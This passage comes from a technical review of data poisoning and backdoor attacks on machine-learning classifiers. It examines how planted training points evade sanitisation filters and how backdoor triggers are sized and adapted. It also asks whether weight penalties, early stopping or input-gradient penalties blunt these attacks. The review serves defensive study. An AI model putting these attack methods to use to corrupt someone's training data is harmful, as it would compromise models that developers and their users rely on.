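Evidence that this can happen on real data comes from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They attacked linear support vector machines whose developer first filters the training data. The attacker adds points equal to 3% of the clean data and knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. The developer discards the 5% of each class that look most suspicious, then trains with the hinge loss, an L2 penalty and no intercept. Koh and colleagues tried five filters, one at a time:

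- The L2 filter, which is unrelated to the L2 penalty, discards points far from the average of their class (the class centroid).
- The slab filter measures distance from the centroid only along the line joining the two centroids.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the points it fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation and discards points that lie far outside them.
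- The nearest-neighbour filter discards points far from their fifth-closest neighbour.

The attacks evade these filters by coordinating the planted points. Koh and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines and logistic regression with a fixed convex set of allowed inputs for each class, an attacker needs at most two distinct planted points, one per class, each repeated many times. Near-identical points have close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them. Repetition also gets around the penalty's limit on the influence of any single point.

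They built three attacks. The influence attack moves the planted points by gradient steps to raise the test loss, much as Biggio and colleagues did in 2012, but keeps them inside the region the filters allow. The other two begin with a decoy, a set of weights with a high test error that still fits the clean training data fairly well. The KKT attack solves directly for planted points that would make training end at the decoy. The min-max attack considers only allowed points that the decoy fits well, and repeatedly adds the one that the current model fits worst.

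| Dataset | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison | Highest error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Barely changed |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam and legitimate email) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

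The attacks produced these errors against whichever filter worked best. Only the influence attack was tried on the two image datasets, and it was too slow to run on IMDB.

The test of the penalty used only the Enron dataset. The attacker designed the poison for a λ of 0.09, the value chosen by validation. Koh and colleagues then trained the developer's model on the same poisoned data with values of λ from 0.009 to 0.9. For attacks against the L2 filter, test error generally rose with λ. At 0.009, the error was below 10% under the influence attack but still 22% under the min-max attack.

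Their explanation is that the attacks don't rely on overfitting. If they did, a stronger penalty should have reduced the damage. Instead, a more constrained model is less able to fit the planted and the honest points together, and if it fits the honest points less well, it makes more mistakes on new ones. The same mechanism operates in the two-feature example, though the experiment doesn't reach the limiting case, because with emails of 100 different words, R² is at least 100, far above a λ of 0.9.

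The attacker assumed a fixed λ, so the influence attack may have failed at λ = 0.009 partly because its poison was designed for the wrong model. An attacker who expected 0.009 might have done better. The min-max result is the safer guide, and it suggests that weakening the penalty tenfold gains the developer very little. At the upper end of the range, the error rose even though the mismatch should have hurt the attacker there too.

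Some of that rise could be underfitting, since 0.9 is ten times the strength that suited clean Enron data. About 70% of the emails are legitimate and the model has no intercept, so a strong enough penalty would tend to make it classify every email as legitimate even without an attack. Separating the two effects would require the error after training on clean data at each λ. Still, Koh and colleagues suggest that developers might want a weaker penalty than they would otherwise use.

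### How the penalty interacts with a filter

The L2 filter discards points based only on their position, so it removes the same ones whatever the value of λ. The change in error must therefore come from the weights that the developer's model learns. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues summarise the result by saying that regularisation makes outlier detectors less effective, which is slightly misleading because this detector removes the same points throughout.

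The loss filter behaves differently because it depends on a trained model. A stronger penalty can make it more effective, because poison that the original model fitted well may have a high loss under the more constrained model and so be removed. The min-max attack is a partial exception. As λ rises from 0.09, the attack at first does more damage even against the loss filter, probably because it uses a cautious threshold, which lets the loss on its points rise somewhat before the filter removes them.

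This supports the idea, raised earlier for regression, that a penalty and a trimming step can complement each other, but only for filters that score points by how well the model fits them. The loss filter also cut the damage sharply when the developer trained with a single pass through the data or replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss. It seems to do well whenever the developer's model differs from the one the attacker planned for. The benefit of combining it with a penalty may not last, because an attacker who knew the new λ could instead choose points with a low loss under the model it produces.

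### What a limit on the weights does guarantee

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for an upper bound on the damage any attack could do to a filtered linear model. They capped the length of the weights at some ρ instead of adding a penalty. The two are closely related, and a smaller ρ corresponds to a larger λ.

The cap rules out what they call overfitting attacks, in which the model does well on the honest training data but badly on new data. For all weights within the cap at once, the average loss on the honest training points differs from the expected loss on new ones by at most

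$$\rho R \left( \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \right)$$

with probability 1 − δ. The product ρR is the largest score the model can give. If it is 10 and there are 25,000 honest points, the gap is at most about 0.2 with 95% confidence. An attacker who wants a high test loss must therefore also cause a high loss on the honest training data. The cap doesn't prevent that.

To bound the loss on the honest data, Steinhardt and colleagues note that it can't exceed the total loss on honest and planted points together, since no loss is negative. The trained model minimises that total, so any other weights within the cap give an upper limit on it. For weights w, the limit is

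$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean } z} \ell(w; z) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in F} \ell(w; z)$$

Here F is the set of points that pass the filter, n is the number of clean points and ε is the number of planted points divided by n. The maximum covers every possible attack because, for fixed weights, the most damaging attack is to plant copies of the single allowed point that the weights fit worst. An algorithm then searches for the weights w that minimise U by alternately finding the worst allowed point and adjusting w. The points it finds make up an actual attack, which shows how close an attacker can get to the bound.

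Tightening the cap can't lower the smallest U, because it only removes candidate weights from the search. In the two-feature example, the weights that fitted everything had a length of about 29, and any cap well below that excludes them. But a smaller ρ also narrows the gap between training and test loss, and which effect is larger depends on the data. These are bounds on the loss, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the error rises.

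The result is approximate because it assumes that the clean dataset is large enough for the gap to be small and that the filter doesn't remove important honest points. It also requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to assess a defence in advance but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

### Why the image tasks held up

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the developer an ideal filter, which combined the L2 and slab filters and used the true centroids. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the ideal filter. They attribute the difference to the number of irrelevant features. A review can contain any of 89,527 words, most of which indicate little about whether the writer liked the film.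 The filter therefore has to accept points from a very large region, even though the two classes are close together.

Irrelevant features help the attacker. Suppose one feature is useful, equal to 0.3 or −0.3 depending on the label, and 100 others are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. Honest inputs lie at a distance of about 10 from their centroid, so an L2 filter has to allow planted points that far out. An honest input spreads this distance over all 100 noise features, while the attacker can put all of it into one. The slab filter doesn't remove the planted points, because their position along the line between the centroids is ordinary.

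If 3% of the points are planted this way, all with label 1, a very strong penalty gives weights proportional to 0.291 on the useful feature and 0.30 on the noise feature. With enough clean data for the other noise to average out, about 39% of clean inputs then get the wrong label, compared with almost none before. A weak penalty avoids nearly all of these errors. A weight of 0.1 on the noise feature is enough to fit the planted points, and the weight on the useful feature can rise to about 4, which makes the noise harmless.

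With 10,000 noise features, the allowed distance grows to about 100, and an attacker needs only 0.3% of the data for the same effect. Later theory is consistent with this. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, linear learners resist indiscriminate poisoning if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker has only a small set of permitted points.

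The image tasks are less safe when the developer has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. With at most 5% poison, both remained resistant to attack. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues shifted the estimated centroids enough to rotate the slab, which let them place points well outside the original region. The error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and to 22% on Dogfish.

### Reconciling the two sets of experiments

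The Enron result seems to contradict the experiments in which a λ learned on trusted examples reduced the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say the two can't be compared directly because the threat models differ.

| | Koh and colleagues, Enron test | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4,137 emails, 5,116 features | 5,000 images, 784 or 3,072 features |
| Poison | Added, 3% | Replaces up to 35% of the clean data |
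| Limits on planted points | Must get past filters | Any valid pixel values |
| Attacker's assumption about λ | Fixed at 0.09 | Anticipates the defender's choice |
| Defender's λ | Ten times lower to ten times higher | Chosen on trusted images |

The filters probably explain much of the difference. Without a filter, an attacker can plant extreme points that give an unpenalised model large, harmful weights, and a penalty limits those weights. On Enron, the filter has already removed the most extreme points. A flexible model can partly fit the remaining poison while still fitting the clean data, so the penalty prevents less harm and the error it adds is more visible.

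The difference in data also matters. Enron has more features than training emails, so a weakly penalised model can easily fit the poison separately from the clean emails. The linear image models have fewer features than examples, and two of the three image tasks have classes that are easy to tell apart. If the clean average is a long vector compared with what the attacker can add, even a very strong penalty leaves the model's weights pointing in roughly the right direction.

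Attack quality may be another reason. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues improve their poison by gradient steps. On Enron, the gradient-based attack was the weakest of the three and the most sensitive to the developer's λ. In the 2017 tests on filtered images, a similar method seemed to get stuck in local optima. A method like min-max might therefore do more harm to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' strongly penalised models than the published curves show.

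A defender who tunes λ on trusted examples will choose a weaker penalty if it gives a lower loss on those examples. On Enron, tuning might well have led to a λ near the bottom of the range. In the image experiments, it led to stronger penalties as the amount of poison increased. Tuning would be a sensible precaution in both cases, but raising λ whenever poisoning is suspected could raise the error on data like Enron.

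No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. Running the Enron test without a filter would show whether the filter reverses the effect of the penalty, and redesigning the attack for each λ would show how much of the pattern comes from the mismatch. It's also unclear why a weak penalty reduces the min-max attack's effect so little when it cuts the influence attack's by more than half. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* reports a similar result without one: with about 1% of MNIST poisoned, a stronger penalty tended to make a planted trigger work better.

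## Whether a weight penalty can stop a backdoor

An availability attack has to spoil predictions on ordinary inputs, so the clean training data counteract it. A backdoor meets much less resistance because its trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, and a model can learn to associate the trigger with any label while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn stamped a tiny cross in the corner of 10% of the handwritten digits other than 0 and relabelled those images as 0. A linear classifier trained on this data with no weight penalty was 87.75% accurate on clean test digits, compared with 88.24% for a model trained without poison. Among the images that both models classified correctly, adding the cross made the poisoned model predict 0 in 79.8% of cases.

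A developer who checked this model on clean digits would have seen accuracy fall by half a percentage point. In other cases, accuracy need not fall at all. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that if clean inputs have no component along the trigger's direction, a poisoned linear model can give the same output as the clean model on every clean input, in which case no amount of trusted clean data would reveal the backdoor.

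A weight penalty might still keep a model from learning the trigger by penalising the weights it needs. Suppose a linear model needs the trigger to raise an input's score by 2, and the trigger is a patch of k white pixels on a black background. The penalty is smallest when each pixel has a weight of 2/k, which adds 4/k to the sum of squared weights. This is 0.44 for a 3 × 3 patch but only 0.11 for a 6 × 6 patch, so the penalty should work best against small triggers. In a linear regression on digits with a 2 × 2 trigger, Granziol and Flynn found that one trigger pixel pushed about 13% of test images into the attacker's class, two pushed 48%, three pushed 88% and all four pushed 98%.

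### Fading the backdoor in

Cinà and colleagues studied how readily a model picks up a backdoor by adding it gradually. They gave the loss on the poisoned points its own weight β, between 0 and 1:

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_{w} \big\{ L(D_c, w) + \beta\, L(D_p, w) + \lambda J(w) \big\}$$

At β = 0 the poisoned samples have no weight in training, and at β = 1 they have full weight. The loss on test images carrying the trigger, with the attacker's label counted as correct, shows how well the model has learned the backdoor at each β. If this loss falls steeply as β rises, the model learns the backdoor easily. In a two-dimensional toy example, a support vector machine with λ = 10 learned the backdoor only at a high β, while one with λ = 1 learned it at a low β.

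They summarise each curve by its slope at β = 0. This slope equals the summed influence of the poisoned training points on the triggered test points, as the influence function estimates it. Since slopes can be very large, they rescale them:

$$S = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{dL}{d\beta}\Big|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

S is near 0 for a model that ignores the trigger and near 1 for one that learns it almost at once. If the loss falls at a rate of 1 per unit of β, S is 0.5, and at a rate of 10 it is 0.94. For convex models, a developer can compute S for many values of λ without retraining on the poison each time. But the calculation requires examples of the trigger, which a real defender would have to guess.

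### Settings that resisted the trigger

The main experiments used pairs of classes from three image collections, such as 7 against 1 from MNIST, aeroplane against frog from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) against truck from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair had 1,500 training and 500 test images. Cinà and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. On MNIST the models worked directly on pixels. For the other two collections, the pretrained network AlexNet first turned each image into a list of features.

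The poison made up 10% of the training data, except in experiments that varied the amount. The trigger was a random 3 × 3 patch in the lower right corner for MNIST, an 8 × 8 patch for CIFAR-10, and a faint pattern over the whole image for Imagenette. The attack was meant to swap the two classes, so each class had its own trigger. A single patch would not have worked on a linear model, because it adds the same amount to every image's score and can push images in only one direction.

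Smaller values of λ and larger shares of poison both made the models learn the backdoor faster. With some settings, the models classified clean images accurately and the trigger mostly failed. For the Gaussian kernel, these settings combined a large λ with a small γ, which sets how quickly the similarity between two images falls with distance. A small γ smooths the decision boundary, so it limits the model's flexibility, as a large λ does. Cinà and colleagues conclude that such a model is flexible enough to learn the original task but not the backdoor as well. They advise developers to regularise as much as possible and accept a small loss of accuracy.

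Doubling the patches to 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 pixels, or making the Imagenette pattern more visible, shrank the range of safe settings. This fits the calculation above. It also means that a developer who picks λ by testing against a small trigger may have no protection against a bigger one, although a bigger trigger makes the poison easier to spot.

For linear classifiers, one sentence in the paper places the safe region among weakly regularised models, which seems to contradict the learning curves and closing advice that support a strong penalty. The cause may be a mix-up of notation. In a comparison of influential training images, the paper labels a support vector machine with λ = 0.01 as complex and one with λ = 0.001 as simple. Those labels are correct only if λ there means C, which is roughly the inverse of the penalty strength. If λ also means C in the sentence about the safe region, the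 contradiction disappears. This is a guess, so the evidence for a safe region is firmer for the Gaussian kernel than for linear models.

### Shorter training and smaller networks

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on all ten Imagenette classes. They limited complexity by training for 10 epochs instead of 50, or by using the smaller ResNet-18, rather than by varying a weight penalty. Success in the table is the share of triggered test images that received the attacker's label.

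| Network | Poison | Success, 10 epochs | Success, 50 epochs | Clean accuracy, 10 epochs | Clean accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 42% | 53% | 95.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 72% | 81% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 88% | 89% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 94% | 95% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

With 5% poison, stopping early reduced the backdoor's success rate by about ten percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. With 15% poison, it reduced the success rate by less than one point and lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount. The choice of network had a larger effect, but even with the best combination the trigger still worked on two images in five.

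The slope S was a poor guide to how often the trigger worked in these networks. Cinà and colleagues estimated S by comparing the loss at β = 0 with the loss at a small positive β, because the exact derivative is unstable in deep networks. With β = 0.01 and 10 epochs of training, S was 0.9955 for ResNet-18 at both levels of poison, although the trigger worked 42% of the time at one level and 88% at the other.

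### A model in which the trigger is the only pattern

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol and Flynn reached a less favourable conclusion about penalties from a mathematical model of ridge regression. Each of the n training inputs has p features, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the inputs are labelled 1 and half −1, regardless of their features. The attacker selects points labelled −1 that make up a fraction ε of the dataset, adds a trigger of length α in a fixed direction to each, and changes their labels to 1.

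When n and p are both large, the score of a new input carrying the trigger follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The attack succeeds if the score is positive, which happens with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Without poison, the probability is one half. Write c for the ratio p/n. The published formulas are equivalent to

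$$\mu = \frac{2\alpha^2\varepsilon\, m}{(1+cm)\,\big(1+\alpha^2\varepsilon(1-\lambda m)\big)}$$

$$\sigma^2 = c\,q\left[1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon\,(1+\alpha^2\varepsilon/c)}{\big(1+\alpha^2\varepsilon(1-\lambda m)\big)^2}\right]$$

Here m is the average of 1/(s + λ) and q is the average of s/(s + λ)², both taken over the principal directions of the clean training inputs, where s is the variance of the inputs along each direction. When there are many more inputs than features, every s is close to 1, so m is about 1/(1 + λ) and q is about 1/(1 + λ)².

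This example uses a trigger of length 3, 1% poison and c = 0.013, the ratio of MNIST's 784 pixels to its 60,000 training images. With λ near 0, μ is 0.18/1.09 = 0.165. The variance σ² is about 0.0132 × 1.057 = 0.0139, so σ is 0.118. With λ = 1, m is 0.502 and q is 0.249, so μ is 0.18 × 0.502/(1.007 × 1.045) = 0.086 and σ is √(0.013 × 0.249 × 1.063) = 0.059.

The published μ appears to be twice as large as it should be. Under a very strong penalty, the weights are just the average of yx divided by λ, and the poisoned points contribute εα/λ along the trigger. A triggered input should then score α²ε/λ on average, but the formula gives 2α²ε/λ. The proof adds 2 to each poisoned label to turn it from −1 into 1, then drops the original labels on the assumption that they balance out. The poisoned points' original labels don't balance out, because they were all −1. The last column below uses half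 the published μ.

| λ | μ as published | σ | Success as published | Success with μ halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.165 | 0.118 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The correction lowers the success rate, but the argument still holds. The penalty weakens the trigger's effect on the score, as the stability bound suggests, but it shrinks the random part of the score slightly more. The score is therefore a little more likely to have the sign the attacker wants. The trigger is the only signal in this model, and statisticians use penalties to recover faint signals from noisy data.

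The poison fraction matters far more than λ. With the corrected μ and λ near 0, the trigger's success rate is 0.53 at 0.1% poison, 0.76 at 1% and 0.94 at 3%. Raising λ to 1 changes each figure by less than two percentage points. The claim that a stronger penalty tends to make a trigger more successful at about 1% poison on MNIST comes from evaluating these formulas at MNIST's ratio of features to images, not from an experiment on the digits. Granziol and Flynn do report a similar result for a deep network on CIFAR-10. At ordinary learning rates and low poison fractions, using less weight decay, the usual form of weight penalty in deep learning, reduced the trigger's success.

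### Adding a real pattern

In the images used by Cinà and colleagues, there is a real difference between the classes, which the random model lacks. A triggered aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, and the trigger has to outweigh that evidence. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case by modelling the two classes as clouds of points centred at equal distances on either side of zero. When that distance is zero, its formula for the mean score reduces to half the published μ, which supports the correction above.

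Their formulas can be used to compare two situations. In both, the trigger has length 10, the poison fraction is 1%, and clean inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction. In the first, the class centres lie 2 from zero and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the centres lie 0.3 from zero and the standard deviation is 0.15. The classes overlap equally in both situations, so they are equally hard to tell apart, but the model needs much larger weights to separate them in the second. The results below assume plenty of training data and squared error.

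| λ | Large pattern: clean accuracy | Large pattern: trigger success | Small pattern: clean accuracy | Small pattern: trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 97% | 60% | 97% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 57% | 97% | 88% |
| 1 | 98% | 38% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 98% | 12% | 82% | Nearly 100% |

The same penalty nearly defeats the backdoor with the large pattern and makes it almost certain to work with the small one. A penalty shrinks weights most in the directions where the training data vary least. Along the trigger, the average squared value of the training data is 2, half of it from the poison. Along the line between the classes, it is 5 for the large pattern and 0.11 for the small one. The penalty therefore mainly suppresses the trigger when the pattern is large, but when the pattern is small it mainly suppresses the evidence that would have outweighed the trigger.

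For a very strong penalty the rule is simple. If b is the distance of each class centre from zero, a typical triggered input gets the attacker's label when

$$\varepsilon\alpha^2 > (1-2\varepsilon)\,b^2$$

In the example the left side is 1, while the right side is 3.9 for the large pattern and 0.09 for the small one.

Handwritten digits are probably closer to the large pattern. A 7 and a 1 differ across many pixels, while the corner that holds the trigger is black in nearly every clean image. A fully white 3 × 3 patch has length 3, so at 10% poison the left side is 0.9. A 6 × 6 patch raises it to 3.6, which fits the finding that larger triggers left fewer safe settings. The match is rough because Cinà and colleagues used random patches and a separate trigger for each class.

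The random-data result applies when the model has little real evidence to offset the trigger. A penalty then changes the backdoor's success only slightly, and tends to raise it. If the classes differ in large, highly variable features and the trigger is short or rare, a strong penalty should help, as most of Cinà and colleagues' results suggest. The worst case is a classifier that relies on small differences, such as slight shifts in features with a narrow range. A moderate penalty can then strengthen the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. In the table, λ = 0.1 raised the trigger's success from 60% to 88% while accuracy stayed at 97%.

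A developer could try to estimate b and the spread of the clean data, but the attacker chooses the trigger's length, its direction and often the poison fraction. Rescaling the features also changes which case applies. Multiplying the small pattern's informative feature by 6.7 turns the small pattern into the large one, so rescaling might help more than any change in λ.

### How an attacker can adapt

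An attacker can use a stronger trigger in training than the one used at test time. For example, a sticker on a real stop sign is limited in size, but the attacker can make it larger in the poisoned training images. Flynn and colleagues found that this helps the attacker only up to a point. If the training trigger is too strong, the model needs only a small weight to fit the poisoned points, and a normal-sized trigger then has little effect. This does not conflict with the results of Cinà and colleagues, who made the trigger larger in both training and testing.

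The attacker's best training strength rises with λ, but adapting to the penalty helps the attacker only slightly in the large-pattern example with λ = 1. An attacker who trains with a trigger of length 14 and later uses one of length 10 succeeds 41% of the time, compared with 38% when both have length 10.

Flynn and colleagues also proved that, for squared error and a trigger unrelated to the classes, the trigger has the strongest effect along the direction in which clean data vary least. A penalty protects most in such directions, as it does for rare words in a spam filter, so it removes much of the advantage an attacker gains by choosing that direction.

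Much longer triggers are harder to stop. The main theorem of Peinemann and colleagues concerns a single poisoned point and a linear classifier trained with the summed hinge loss and an L2 penalty. The attacker knows n, λ and general limits on the data, but none of the training points. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², one point of length r in a random direction is enough, with high probability, if

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4\lambda}\right)$$

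R is the greatest length of a clean input, and τ limits how closely any clean input lines up with the trigger. A stronger penalty makes the attacker use a longer point, but sometimes only slightly longer. If clean inputs have no component along the trigger, τ is zero and the required length is √λ, so λ = 100 requires a length of 10. With 1,500 clean inputs, R = 10 and τ = 0.1, the required length is about 1,500, and setting λ to 100 adds less than 0.1.

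These lengths are sufficient, but Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter points often worked on real datasets. The trigger in the proof is B times as long as the planted point, where B is the largest score that a clean input can receive. Rejecting or shortening unusually long inputs, both in training and in use, may therefore block this attack at any λ. It would also restore the limit on input length that the stability bound needs.

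## Weight decay, input-gradient penalties and other regularisers in deep networks

The stability bound applies only to convex losses, and deep networks have no comparable guarantee. Developers regularise deep networks mostly to improve accuracy. They penalise large weights or steep functions, stop training early, vary the training images or limit each example's gradient. Some of these methods weaken poisoning considerably, but most of the evidence comes from experiments against particular attacks.

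### Why the convex guarantee fails

A deep network's loss curves downwards in some directions, and weight decay with a typical λ of 0.0005 usually adds far too little upward curvature to cancel this. The penalised objective can then have many minima, and a few poisoned points may determine which one training reaches. Deep networks also tend to have enough weights to fit every training point, including mislabelled ones.

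Depth can remove the protection of an L2 penalty even when the model stays linear in its inputs. Suppose each feature passes through two weights, so that the score is Σuⱼvⱼxⱼ and the overall weight on a feature is wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. The L2 penalty on the two layers is (λ/2)Σ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For a given wⱼ, feature j's share of this penalty is smallest when uⱼ and vⱼ are equal in size, and it is then λ|wⱼ|. An L2 penalty on the layers therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the overall weights, which is the penalty that allowed a single training point to determine which of two identical features the LASSO kept.

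Most image networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. If the weights feeding into such a layer shrink by half, the layer scales the signal back up and the network's output stays the same. A weight penalty can thus shrink these weights without making the function simpler. It mainly affects the speed of learning. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so a step of gradient descent changes the weights' direction about four times as much.

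### How many poisoned copies a weight penalty can hold back

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* approaches deep networks through kernel ridge regression, which fits a ridge model using a measure of similarity between inputs. Very wide networks behave like this under certain training conditions. In the paper's model, the attacker plants m nearly identical points with label y. They shift the score of a triggered test input by

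$$\Delta = \frac{k_0\, y\, m}{n\lambda + k\, m}$$

Here k is the similarity of the poisoned points to one another, and k₀ is their similarity to the test input. This example uses k₀ = k = 1 and a target label of 1.

| Poisoned points m | Shift when nλ = 10 | Shift when nλ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

If the penalty is ten times stronger, the attacker needs ten times as many points to produce the same shift, but as the attacker adds points, the shift approaches k₀y/k for any λ. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n shows that the shift depends on ε and λ only through the ratio ε/λ, as in the stability bound.

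The formula assumes that clean training points have a negligible effect on the model's prediction for the triggered input. In practice, a clean image that resembles the triggered one counteracts the poison's effect, and the penalty weakens this counteraction too, so a developer can't use the formula to determine when the prediction flips.

It also treats similarity as fixed, whereas a deep network learns which images count as similar. Granziol measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In the network's last layer of features, the average clean image of each non-target class was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the attacker's target class. Adding the trigger reduced that distance to between 1.1 and 1.8 units. Training had made the network represent very different images almost identically, which is when a few poisoned points reinforce each other most.

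### Penalising steep functions

A trigger is a small change to an input that causes a large change in the output, so the function has to be steep somewhere along the way. If a trigger of length 2 must raise the score by 4, the average slope between the clean and triggered image is at least 2. An input-gradient penalty makes steepness expensive. It adds to the training loss a multiple of the squared gradient of each example's loss with respect to the input pixels:

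$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\, \big\|\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\big\|^2 \right]$$

The coefficient κ sets the strength of the input-gradient penalty. The penalty depends on the function the network computes, so rescaling weights in front of a normalisation layer doesn't reduce it. For a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector, and *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* finds that penalising this gradient is the same as raising λ in ridge regression.

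The method is closely related to adversarial training, in which the developer trains on inputs that have each been shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. A shift of length r in that direction raises the loss by about r times the length of the input gradient, so training on the shifted inputs is roughly the same as penalising that length. Granziol penalises the square of the length instead. A penalised support vector machine is equivalent to a robust one for the same reason.

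The price is a reduced capacity to fit data. In the kernel model, one can split any function into slow and fast variations. The penalised model keeps a fraction of each variation equal to

$$\frac{s}{s + \lambda + \kappa\omega^2}$$

where ω is its frequency and s is the strength the kernel gives it. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the model keeps 91% of every variation when κ is zero. With κ = 0.1, it keeps 83% at a frequency of 1 but only 9% at a frequency of 10. It loses fine detail whether the detail comes from poison or from honest images.

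Granziol proves that training error must rise with κ and calls the resulting trade-off unavoidable. But the theorem covers only the fit to the training data, and a looser fit sometimes improves accuracy on new data. The claim that clean accuracy must fall therefore depends on the experiments.

With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty acts like a larger length scale, the distance over which two inputs count as similar, so it makes all inputs more alike. The paper seems to get this backwards when it concludes that poisoned points become less likely to count as near-copies of the triggered input. A better explanation is that a triggered image also becomes more similar to its own clean original, so the correctly labelled original counteracts the poison more strongly. For a trigger of length 3, this similarity rises from 0.32 to 0.88 when the length scale grows from 2 to 6.

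A second theorem shows that the penalty, acting alone, shrinks the input gradient fastest in the directions where it is largest, which would include the trigger's direction. The proof leaves out the training loss, which is lower when the network uses the trigger, so it does not establish whether the penalty's effect would outweigh that of the loss.

The penalty also has two weaknesses. It measures steepness only at the training points, so a function can be flat at a clean image and at its triggered copy, yet steep between them. The gradient of the loss also nearly vanishes once the network is confident. With the logistic loss, a correct score of 10 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 22,000. This may partly explain why the experiments needed values of κ in the tens of thousands.

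### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks from scratch on both datasets, with an L-shaped trigger. In the main experiments, each time the program loaded an image from outside the target class, it randomly either added the trigger and changed the label or left the image unchanged. This corresponds to an attacker inside the training pipeline. Because the random draw is repeated at every load, even a 2% poison fraction puts the trigger on about 84% of the eligible images at least once in 90 epochs.

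On both datasets, the trigger worked more often as the poison fraction grew, and raising κ gave the trade-off between protection and test accuracy described earlier. When Granziol instead fixed in advance which images carried the trigger, as an attacker who can only alter stored data must, the results were similar, though the attack was slightly weaker. Against a different backdoor, which warps the whole image almost imperceptibly, the penalty also reduced the attack's success more than it reduced accuracy.

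Data augmentation (random cropping and flipping) did not stop the backdoor by itself, but when it was combined with the gradient penalty, the attacker needed a much larger poison fraction. The published code crops and flips each image before adding the trigger, so augmentation never moves or cuts off the trigger. If an attacker poisoned stored images instead, augmentation could do both, and might work better than it did here.

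The next table gives results with augmentation and 2% poison. The dataset is presumably CIFAR-10, since these accuracies would be very high for CIFAR-100.

| κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Trigger success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Trigger success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

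Only one of the six settings stops the backdoor, and it has the lowest accuracy. Networks of this type usually exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 without a penalty, so this setting probably lowers accuracy by more than 15 points.

Granziol trained for longer in the hope of recovering some of the lost accuracy. This recovered three to four points, but at the strongest penalty it also raised the trigger's success rate from 7% to 71%. Granziol sees some improvement in the overall trade-off, but the table supports this only weakly. Training for 450 epochs at κ = 30,000 gives 1.4 points more accuracy than 90 epochs at κ = 10,000, with the same trigger success. But 450 epochs at κ = 100,000 gives almost the same results as 90 epochs at κ = 30,000. Short training seems to act as a penalty itself, as it did in the smaller effects that Cinà and colleagues measured on ResNets. Part of the increase in trigger success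 may also arise because each eligible image carries the trigger about nine times over 450 epochs, compared with about twice over 90.

The paper describes the penalised and augmented networks as the first known to be immune to data poisoning. That claim is too strong, because the paper tested only two kinds of trigger and an attacker who doesn't adapt. An attacker who expects the penalty could use a longer trigger, which can change the score by the same amount with a smaller input gradient.

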